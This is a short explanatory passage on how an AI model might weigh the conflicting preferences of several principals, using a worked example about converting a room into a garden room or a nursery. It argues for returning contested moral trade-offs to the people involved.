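Suppose instead that Lena's weight is equally likely to be 1.5 or 3 times the others'. The garden room has an expected total of 2.51 and the nursery 2.45. If the assistant learned the weight first, it would choose the garden room at 1.5 and the nursery at 3, for an expected total of 2.69. Learning the weight raises the expected total by about 0.175 on Mara's scale, where the step from an empty room to a workshop is 1. The assistant should ask about the weight if the delay and bother of asking would lower the total by less than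 that.

If the assistant asks Lena how much she cares, she has a reason to exaggerate. If it instead asks for her reasons, such as whether sawdust triggers her asthma, she can still lie, but the others can ask for evidence. Asking for reasons can also reveal a better option, such as a nursery that folds away at weekends.

Sometimes the facts are clear and the principals still disagree about whose interests should count for more. The assistant should then return the decision to them, unless they have told it what rule to use. If it picks the weights without telling them, it makes a moral decision that nobody authorized. If waiting would cause harm, it can take a temporary step that is easy to reverse, tell all three what it did and why, and leave the permanent choice to them.
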